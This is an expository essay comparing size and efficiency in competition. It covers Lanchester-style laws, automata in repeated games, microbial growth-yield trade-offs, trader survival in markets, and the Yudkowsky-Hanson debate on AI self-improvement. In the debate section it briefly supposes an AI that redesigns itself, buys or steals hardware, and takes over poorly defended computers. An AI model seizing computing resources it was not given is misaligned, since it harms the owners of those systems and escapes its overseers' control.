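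| Law | Exponent on numbers | Quality that three times the numbers can offset | Numbers needed against ten times the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 9 times | 3.2 times |
| Linear | 1 | 3 times | 10 times |
| Hartley's fit | 0.7 | 2.2 times | 27 times |

With 20 times B's numbers, A wins easily under the square law and clearly under the linear law, but loses narrowly with Hartley's exponent. The square law is therefore better as an estimate of how much numbers help in ideal conditions than as a forecast.

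### Matching pennies between machines

In a contest of wits, extra resources help only if they let a player predict the opponent. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The guesser wins a penny if the coins match, and the hider wins a penny if they differ. The hider can break even on average by tossing a fair coin, whatever the guesser does. If the guesser can foresee every move, the hider loses a penny a round. This is the hider's worst guaranteed payoff, meaning the most it can be sure of when the opponent knows its move in advance.

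Game theorists often measure a player's size with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current state and the opponent's move. A machine that alternates heads and tails needs two states, as does one that plays heads until its opponent first plays tails and then plays tails for ever. The complexity of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out.

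In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; journal version 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much larger one automaton must be than another to profit from its size. Each player picks an automaton before the game, possibly at random. The machines then play forever, and each player's score is the average payoff per round.

A large enough machine can identify its opponent. If the smaller automaton has n states and k possible moves, and the larger one has h possible moves, the smaller player can choose among kⁿ · n^(hn) automata. Ben-Porath's machine sets aside n states for each of them, so its size is:

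n · kⁿ · n^(hn)

In matching pennies with n = 5, this comes to 5 × 2⁵ × 5¹⁰, or about 1.56 billion states. The machine starts by playing the best reply to the first automaton on its list. If the opponent makes a move that this automaton would not make, the machine switches to one that fits all the moves so far. If the opponent never makes such a move, the machine's predictions are right even if the opponent is a different automaton. The list is finite, so the machine eventually stops switching and holds the opponent to its worst guaranteed payoff.

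The size of this machine grows roughly as exp(c · n · ln n), where c is a constant. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, showed that a smaller machine, with slightly more than 2ⁿ states, is enough in matching pennies when n is large. Neyman's machine guesses a sequence of moves at random and tries another whenever a guess fails. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that the guesser already wins nearly as much as possible with about 1.999ⁿ states, so there is no sudden change at 2ⁿ.

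### How random choice protects the smaller player

Ben-Porath's main theorem concerns guessers that are larger than the hider but not exponentially larger. If the hider has n states, the guesser has m, and (ln m)/n approaches zero as n grows, then the guesser's average gain also approaches zero. This covers a guesser with n² states, or even n¹⁰⁰. More generally, under the same condition, the larger player's average payoff in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, approaches what it would get if both players were unlimited.

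The smaller player gets this protection by choosing its automaton at random. Suppose the hider has 1,000 states. Before the game, it tosses a coin 1,000 times, stores the results, and repeats them forever. Suppose the guesser has a million states. Its current state holds everything it has learned from earlier rounds, so it can begin each repetition in only a million ways. From any one starting state, its chance of guessing at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses correctly is at most about two in a billion. The chance that any of the million starting states does so well is therefore at most about 0.2%. The hider can be 99.8% sure that the guesser won't guess 60% of the tosses correctly in any repetition, however long the game lasts.

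The guesser's chance of success from a given starting state falls exponentially as the sequence gets longer, so the guesser needs exponentially many states to compensate. This length would not protect a hider that always used the same well-known sequence, because the guesser could have the answers built in.

### A weaker player can blackmail a stronger one

In matching pennies, the smaller player can at best avoid losing. In games where both sides can gain, its limits may even help it. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) considers a player limited to finite automata against one with no limits. It requires each automaton to be connected, meaning it can reach any state from any other.

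Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that requiring the limited player's automaton to be connected rules out "vengeful" strategies, which can punish an opponent forever for one early move. When the limited player can't use such strategies, the unlimited player can safely experiment until it knows how to respond. Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton, but the limited player can take advantage of this.

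In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the limited player chooses this automaton, which starts in state 1:

| State | Its move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Go to state 2 | Go to state 3 |
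| 2 | Cooperate | Go to state 1 | Go to state 3 |
| 3 | Defect | Go to state 1 | Stay in state 3 |

An opponent that always cooperates alternates between 0 and 3 points, an average of 1.5 a round, while the automaton averages 3.5. An opponent that always defects gets 1 point a round. One that defects only when the automaton cooperates gets 0, 4 and 0 points in a repeating cycle, an average of 1.33. The best reply is therefore to always cooperate, and an unlimited player is certain to find it.

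The automaton is strong because no opponent can change its demands. The dominance argument still applies, since the larger player could run the same three-state program. But if both players run it, both defect in every round and get 1 point each. The larger player gains from copying the program only if the smaller one finds out in time to choose a different automaton.

Blackmail fails in zero-sum games because the limited player cannot reward its opponent for giving in without losing the same amount itself. Gilboa and Samet proved that in these games the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, to its worst guaranteed payoff.

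### Limits that make cooperation possible

Size limits can also help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, each player does better by defecting in the last round, because the other can't punish it afterwards. Both players know this, so cooperating in round 99 can't earn cooperation in round 100, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, both players defect throughout. Yet people in experiments often cooperate.

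Abraham Neyman offered an explanation for cooperation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). In a 100-round game, an automaton with fewer than 100 states cannot cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the last, because it cannot count that far. Two such automata can therefore cooperate throughout, since neither player can switch to a machine of the same size that defects only at the end.

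The theorem covers much larger machines too. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. Some of these machines have far more states than there are rounds, but an equilibrium can still stop them from counting to the end by requiring a complicated sequence of moves that uses up their states.

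Neyman's later survey shows that the players can come close to full cooperation as long as the smaller automaton's size grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, even if the other automaton has no size limit. If both automata are exponentially large in the number of rounds, constant defection is again the only equilibrium, which leaves both players worse off.

### What a count of states leaves out

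Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a machine can have, so a guesser that needs exponentially many states may still need little memory. A machine with 1.56 billion states needs only 31 bits, or just under four bytes, to keep track of them. The million-state guesser that could not predict 1,000 stored coin tosses had only 20 bits. A guesser with about 127 bytes could record all 1,000 tosses in the first repetition, keep its place in the sequence, and win every later round.

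The two players are much closer in size when measured in bits than the theorem suggests. The hider needs about n bits to store its sequence, and the guesser needs slightly more than n bits to copy it. Ben-Porath extended the theorem to a large class of other complexity measures, but that class excludes bits of memory, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of bits.

A hider that tosses a new coin in every round is much safer than one that repeats stored tosses. Neyman notes that an automaton allowed to randomise during play can do this with a single state. No opponent of any size can beat it in matching pennies. A smaller player can therefore protect itself with a source of randomness that the opponent cannot read.

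State counts also don't measure how long a player takes to move. An automaton with a billion states moves as quickly as one with two, but a real player may need more time to use more memory. The number of rounds also matters, because Neyman's proof guarantees the random-guessing machine's success only for games of at least n³ · 2ⁿ rounds. For n = 50, that many rounds would take about 4,500 years at a billion rounds a second.

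Fortnow and Whang found a much faster method for matching pennies. Their program learns about the automaton from each wrong guess, and it learns enough to win after a number of rounds polynomial in n. No such method exists for the prisoner's dilemma, because an automaton can act like a combination lock, defecting until its opponent plays a secret sequence of n − 1 moves and then letting the opponent exploit it. With 31 states, finding the sequence can take more than a billion rounds, and more computation doesn't help, because the opponent can test a sequence only by playing it.

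Finally, the theorems leave out the work of finding a good strategy. Ben-Porath assumes each player can consider every automaton up to its size limit, and suggests thinking of the players as unlimited but having to act through limited machines. In matching pennies, there are about 10²³ automata with ten states. A real agent with a large memory may never find the strategy that would make use of it, just as a designer may never find a bounded-optimal program.

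### Which contests reward size

Size helps most when all of a player's resources can act on the opponent at once. This favours the larger player, A, in open battle, so the smaller player, B, will try to avoid one. MacKay suggests firing from scattered, disguised positions so that the enemy has to fire blindly. This removes much of the benefit of A's numbers, and B loses nothing if it can still aim its own fire.

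In contests of prediction, size helps the larger player, A, only if its opponent, B, has habits, and only up to the size A needs to record and recognise them. If B repeats a pattern that takes 40 units of memory to store, A does better with 50 units than with 30, but no better with 1,000 than with 50. Size doesn't help A if B makes a fresh random choice each time. Prediction also doesn't help against perfect play in games such as noughts and crosses, where a player can always find a move that is safe even if the opponent expects it.

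When both players can gain from an agreement, the ability to commit to a demand can matter more than size. A could try to protect itself by announcing that it will reject any unequal split, but this works only if B believes it. An agent known to work out the best reply to everything will have trouble convincing the other player.

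## Whether competition over time favours size or efficiency

Two armies or two automata start a contest with fixed resources, but companies, species and research groups compete for much longer and can reinvest what they gain. An efficient agent may then grow faster than a larger, more wasteful rival and eventually overtake it, if it survives and has room to grow.

### The catch-up time

Suppose a large agent starts with resources R₁ and grows at the rate g₁, while a small one starts with R₂ and grows at the faster rate g₂. If both rates stay constant, after t years they have:

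R₁ · e^(g₁t) and R₂ · e^(g₂t)

Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which the small agent catches up:

t = ln(R₁ / R₂) / (g₂ − g₁)

If the large agent starts with a 100-fold lead and grows exponentially at a yearly rate of 0.2, while the small one grows at 0.5, the small agent catches up after ln(100) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 4.6 / 0.3, or about 15 years. By then the large agent has grown about 22-fold and the small one about 2,150-fold.

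How long a lead lasts is proportional to the logarithm of its starting size, so a lead of 10,000 times would last 31 years, only twice as long as a lead of 100 times. Halving the difference in growth rates also doubles the time.

Agents A and B show how efficiency can lead to growth. Suppose each unit of result lets an agent add half a unit of computing a year. A produces a tenth of a unit of result per unit of computing, so its computing grows at a yearly rate of 0.05. B produces a full unit, so its computing grows at a rate of 0.5. B overtakes A in results after ln 2 / 0.45, or about 1.5 years, and in computing after ln 20 / 0.45, or about 6.7 years.

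### What can stop the smaller agent

These sums assume that both agents can keep growing at the same rate at any size. Fixed costs are one reason a small agent may not. If an agent with growth rate g must spend an amount F every year just to keep going, its resources change at the rate:

dR/dt = gR − F

An agent grows only if its resources R exceed F/g, its minimum scale. In the earlier example of a 100-fold lead, the large agent starts with 100 units and the small one with 1. If F is 0.4, the small agent still grows, but it takes about 21 years to catch up instead of 15. If F is 0.6, the small agent runs out of resources after 3.6 years, while F barely affects the large agent.

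A limit on total resources can also protect a lead. Suppose there are only 1,000 units for the two agents to share, and neither can take units from the other. They use up the supply after about 10.5 years, when the large agent has 812 units and the small one 188.

The large agent may also attack before it loses its lead. Under Lanchester's square law, it could win at any time in the first 11.5 years against a rival whose units are ten times as effective. Even without an attack, if the small agent faced a 5% risk of ruin each year, it would have slightly less than a 50% chance of surviving long enough to catch up.

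### Fast and thrifty microbes

Biologists can watch this kind of competition over many generations. Cells get energy from food by making a molecule called ATP, and many face a trade-off between making ATP quickly and making as much as possible from each unit of food. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, used simulations and biochemical evidence to study the consequences of this trade-off.

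Suppose a fast cell takes in 10 units of food an hour and makes 2 ATP from each, while an efficient one takes in 5 units and makes 3 ATP from each. The fast cell makes 20 ATP an hour and the efficient one 15. If they share their food, the fast cell grows faster and eats what the efficient one leaves. If each has its own supply of 300 units, the fast cell gets 600 ATP in total and the efficient one 900. Pfeiffer and his colleagues therefore describe efficiency as a form of cooperation. They argue that it may evolve where cells live in separate places, so that not every competitor can reach the food they save.

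In *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested both situations with two strains of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*. When glucose is plentiful, the ordinary strain turns it into lactate and makes 2 ATP from each molecule. A mutant that lacks one enzyme makes 3 ATP from each molecule but grows more slowly. The mutant made up about 80% of the population at the start.

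In one treatment, the strains shared a flask, and the researchers moved 1% of the culture to fresh food after each round of growth. Within two transfers, the mutant's share fell below 0.003%. In the other, they enclosed single cells in tiny droplets, each with its own food. After each round, they broke the droplets open, mixed the cells and enclosed them again. By the fourth transfer, the mutant made up 99.33% of the population.

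The mutant lost in the flask despite its large head start, and its efficiency helped only when its rival could not eat its food. The extra ATP probably does not explain the mutant's whole gain in the droplets, because a 50% advantage per round would have raised its share from 80% to only about 95% in four rounds.

Not every organism faces the trade-off between speed and yield. McCully and colleagues also mixed four strains, including *E. coli*, which had both a higher growth rate and a higher yield than the others. *E. coli* came to dominate in both the flask and the droplets, although the droplets were the only setting where all four strains survived. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that yeast that consumed glucose faster had a lower yield when glucose was limited, but the pattern disappeared when the analysis included a rich medium.

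Some apparent waste is also useful later. *E. coli* growing quickly on glucose releases acetate, which still contains energy. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) grew it in separate droplets for 53 transfers, expecting it to waste less, but it went on releasing as much acetate as before. The strain they studied most closely produced more offspring mainly by making smaller cells. Unlike *L. lactis*, *E. coli* can eat its by-product once the glucose runs out, so it can grow fast first and recover much of the energy afterwards. Measuring only the first phase would understate its efficiency.

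By-products can also hurt competitors. In *Coevolution with bacteria drives the evolution of aerobic fermentation in Lachancea kluyveri* (2017), Zhou, Swamy and colleagues grew a yeast together with bacteria, and the yeast evolved to make enough alcohol to kill the bacteria. The researchers calculated that the speed of fermentation alone would not have given the yeast an overall growth advantage.

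Neither fast growth nor efficient growth has to win outright. Wortel, Bosdriesz and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat*, modelled yeast in a vessel with a steady flow of fresh food. Fermenting cells grow fast and wastefully, but the alcohol they release slows fermentation. They do worse as they become more common, so efficient cells can coexist with them indefinitely. *Bacterial community dynamics as a result of growth-yield trade-off* reports a simulation of bacteria growing in layers. Fast growers dominated under direct competition whatever the starting mix, but when the two species did not interfere with each other, the efficient one eventually overtook the fast one.

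### The maximum power principle

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living things "so far as compatible with the constraints". The constraints include competitors, predators and the supply of food. Ecologists call this idea the maximum power principle.

Power is the rate at which an organism turns energy into useful forms, while efficiency is the share of the energy that it turns into useful forms. Suppose an organism's efficiency falls steadily as it works faster, so that at speed v it converts a share 1 − v of its food. Its power is then:

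v · (1 − v)

The organism's power is highest, at 0.25, when its speed v is 0.5 and it wastes half its food. At v = 0.1 it wastes only a tenth, but its power is 0.09. But if food arrives at a rate of only 0.1, the slow organism still gets 0.09, while the fast one converts half of what arrives and gets 0.05. Which speed gives more power therefore depends on the food supply.

Lotka drew a similar distinction. When the energy supply is fixed, the most economical organism has the advantage. When there are untapped sources of energy, economy still helps, but among equally economical organisms, the one better at finding new sources will win.

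Supporters and critics of the maximum power principle disagree about how much it explains. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, holds that it must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, defends a version of it but calls its simplest form a truism. If all else is equal, the microbe that uses the food in a dish fastest will obviously grow fastest. Once the dish is full, a microbe can expand only by displacing others, and the fastest grower is usually not the best at that. Trees grow slowly and put much of their energy into wood, yet forests dominate many landscapes because wood secures their access to light for a long time.

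The principle is also hard to test. Researchers seldom know every alternative that could have evolved, or which uses of energy count as useful. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, adds that Lotka meant energy available to do work, which later writers often confused with energy in general. Researchers can always attribute an unexpected winner to some constraint, so the principle predicts little until someone specifies the constraints in advance. Lotka's distinction between fixed and expandable supplies is more useful for comparing a large and a small agent.

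### Do accurate traders end up with the money?

Economists have made similar arguments about firms and investors. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they make profits, whether they planned well or were lucky. He imagined travellers choosing roads at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew about the petrol. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition removes firms that fail to act as if they were maximising profits, and that traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to better-informed ones.

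Alchian's argument requires only that survivors do better than their rivals. In his example, selection cannot favour the road with petrol stations if no traveller happens to take it. Friedman's conclusion about traders is stronger and depends on the kind of mistake the traders make.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied traders who misjudge how much returns vary. Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who keeps a share f of their wealth in shares has typical yearly growth, above the safe rate, of:

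0.06f − 0.02f²

In the standard model, an investor who believes the variance is half its true value buys twice as many shares as one who estimates it correctly. If a cautious investor with accurate beliefs sets f at 0.5, their wealth grows at 2.5% a year. A trader with the same attitude to risk who underestimates the variance by half sets f at 1, and their wealth grows at 4%. If the two start with equal wealth, the mistaken trader has about a 93% chance of being richer after 100 years.

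The mistake helps only because the accurate investor chose less risk than the fastest growth requires. A trader who thinks the variance is a sixth of its true size will borrow to hold shares worth three times their wealth, and their wealth will then grow only at the safe rate. De Long and colleagues also assume the mistaken traders do not affect prices. The accurate investor's decision is not necessarily worse, since they may prefer a smaller fortune to a riskier one.

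Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, considered whole economies in which traders do affect prices. Their main result covers complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. It extends to any allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In these cases, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. For an event that repeats independently, with total resources staying within fixed limits, a trader's prospects depend on:

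ln β − D

β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience: at 0.95, a benefit in the next period is worth 95% as much as the same benefit now. D is the relative entropy of the true probabilities from the trader's beliefs, in nats. A trader with a lower total than someone else in the market eventually loses almost everything.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this, and another thinks the coin is fair, so their values of D are 0 and 0.020. If they are equally patient, the accurate trader ends up with nearly all the wealth, however little they had at the start. But if the accurate trader is less patient, with a β of 0.95 compared with 0.98 for the mistaken trader, their totals are −0.051 and −0.040, and the mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth instead.

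Selection of this kind can be slow. If both traders are equally patient and value wealth logarithmically, the accurate one gains on the other at 0.020 per round. By the catch-up formula, the accurate trader would need about 230 rounds to overcome a 100-fold disadvantage.

Blume and Easley also found that markets favour traders who learn from evidence, as long as they do not rule out the truth from the start. Among these traders, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better. In later work, they showed that meeting the earlier conditions does not guarantee survival.

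This result can fail in real markets because they are incomplete. If traders cannot bet on everything they disagree about, a pessimist may save more than an accurate trader and become richer. A small agent can therefore reliably grow large by being accurate only if it can trade on its better predictions and is about as patient as the other agents.

### Reinvesting intelligence

In these models, agents accumulate wealth but do not use it to become better at making decisions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what would happen if an AI could spend its gains on faster computers and better algorithms for itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to k new ones on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

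The time each cycle takes also matters. The reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because some of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. If each cycle lasts τ years, the yearly growth rate is:

g = ln(k) / τ

Yudkowsky described three positions on the returns to reinvesting intelligence:

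- Intelligence fizzle (k below 1): Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step of progress. If work w improves an AI by only log₂(w), then 1,000 units of work bring 9.97 units of improvement. Adding that improvement to the work raises the return only to 9.98.
- Intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1): The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially. A single AI would contribute only a small part of all research, so growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
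- Intelligence explosion (k well above 1): Human ancestors became much more capable without exponentially longer periods of evolution. People have also built science and industry without being able to redesign their brains. An AI that could redesign itself, and buy or steal more hardware, should improve much faster.

Yudkowsky defended the third position, but he called the size of the returns an open problem and asked for models that historical evidence could refute.

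For a large and a small agent, it is important how growth depends on size. Suppose both use equally good methods and grow at the rate dR/dt = c · R^p. The table starts the agents at 100 units and 1 unit, and sets c so that the large one's initial growth rate is always 0.2 a year:

| Returns to size | Large agent after four years | Small agent after four years | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (p = ½) | 196 | 25 | 8 times |
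| Constant (p = 1) | 223 | 2.2 | 100 times |
| Increasing (p = 2) | 500 | 1.01 | 496 times |

The small agent narrows the gap with the large agent without a better method if returns diminish, but if returns increase, even a method ten times as good would leave it with only 1.09 units after four years. The increasing-returns model cannot hold for long, since it predicts infinite resources for the large agent after five years, but a short period of such growth could still decide the contest.

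Hanson set out his opposing view in 2008 in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan could work.

The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

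Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped people think but did not change their brains. Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence that a brilliant method can fail for lack of money and users, but weaker evidence about an AI that does its own research.

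### Copying a better method

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Large differences in resources widen the gap, as do early wins that make later ones easier. Information leaks narrow the gap by letting competitors copy whatever works. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less unequal outcomes than the origin of life, after which one form seems to have eliminated all others.

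The effect of copying on the catch-up time can be large. Suppose the large agent gradually learns the small one's method, so that the difference in their growth rates shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt). Added up over all future years, the small agent's advantage comes to (g₂ − g₁)/λ, so it catches up only if:

(g₂ − g₁) / λ > ln(R₁ / R₂)

When the large agent starts with a 100-fold lead and a growth rate of 0.2, and the small agent starts with a growth rate of 0.5, the small agent catches up only if λ is below 0.065. This means the large agent must close less than about 6% of the gap in growth rates each year. At λ = 0.1, the lead shrinks to fivefold and stays there.

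The large agent could also buy the small agent's method. If it spends 10 of its 100 units and can use the method at once, its remaining 90 units grow at 0.5 a year instead of 0.2. After about four months, it has as much as it would have had without the purchase.

The small agent can't copy the large one's resources in this way. It has to earn them, borrow them or persuade somebody to invest, and survive in the meantime. Keeping its method secret slows copying, but also cuts the small agent off from the community that Hanson considered necessary for progress. However, a large agent may not recognise the better method, or may be unable to use it without reorganising.

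Yudkowsky also pointed out that several agents can use the same good design unless patents prevent it, while an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep others out. Larger agents therefore seem to have the advantage wherever methods spread within a few years and resources do not. More efficient agents have a better chance where they can keep their methods to themselves and keep what those methods earn.

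### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could find out which effect dominates in an industry by following firms of different sizes and recording how much each gains from reinvesting the same amount. Comparing firms with similar methods would show whether returns rise or fall with size. The records must include firms that failed, because a sample of survivors would hide the minimum scale and the yearly risk of ruin.

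They would also need to measure how long competitors take to adopt one another's methods. In AI, the yearly efficiency gains of language models come from both a developer's own discoveries and the methods it copies. A list of important methods, with the dates when each developer first used them, would help to separate the two and estimate λ. If λ multiplied by the logarithm of the lead exceeds the difference in growth rates, the larger developer will stay ahead.

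Microbes allow a more direct experiment. McCully and colleagues compared fully shared food with almost fully private food, and noted that partial privacy can be enough to preserve slower strains. Researchers could vary the share of food that is private in steps and start the thrifty strain at 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the population. The results would show how much private food the thrifty strain needs to win, and whether a larger rival raises that amount or only delays the outcome.
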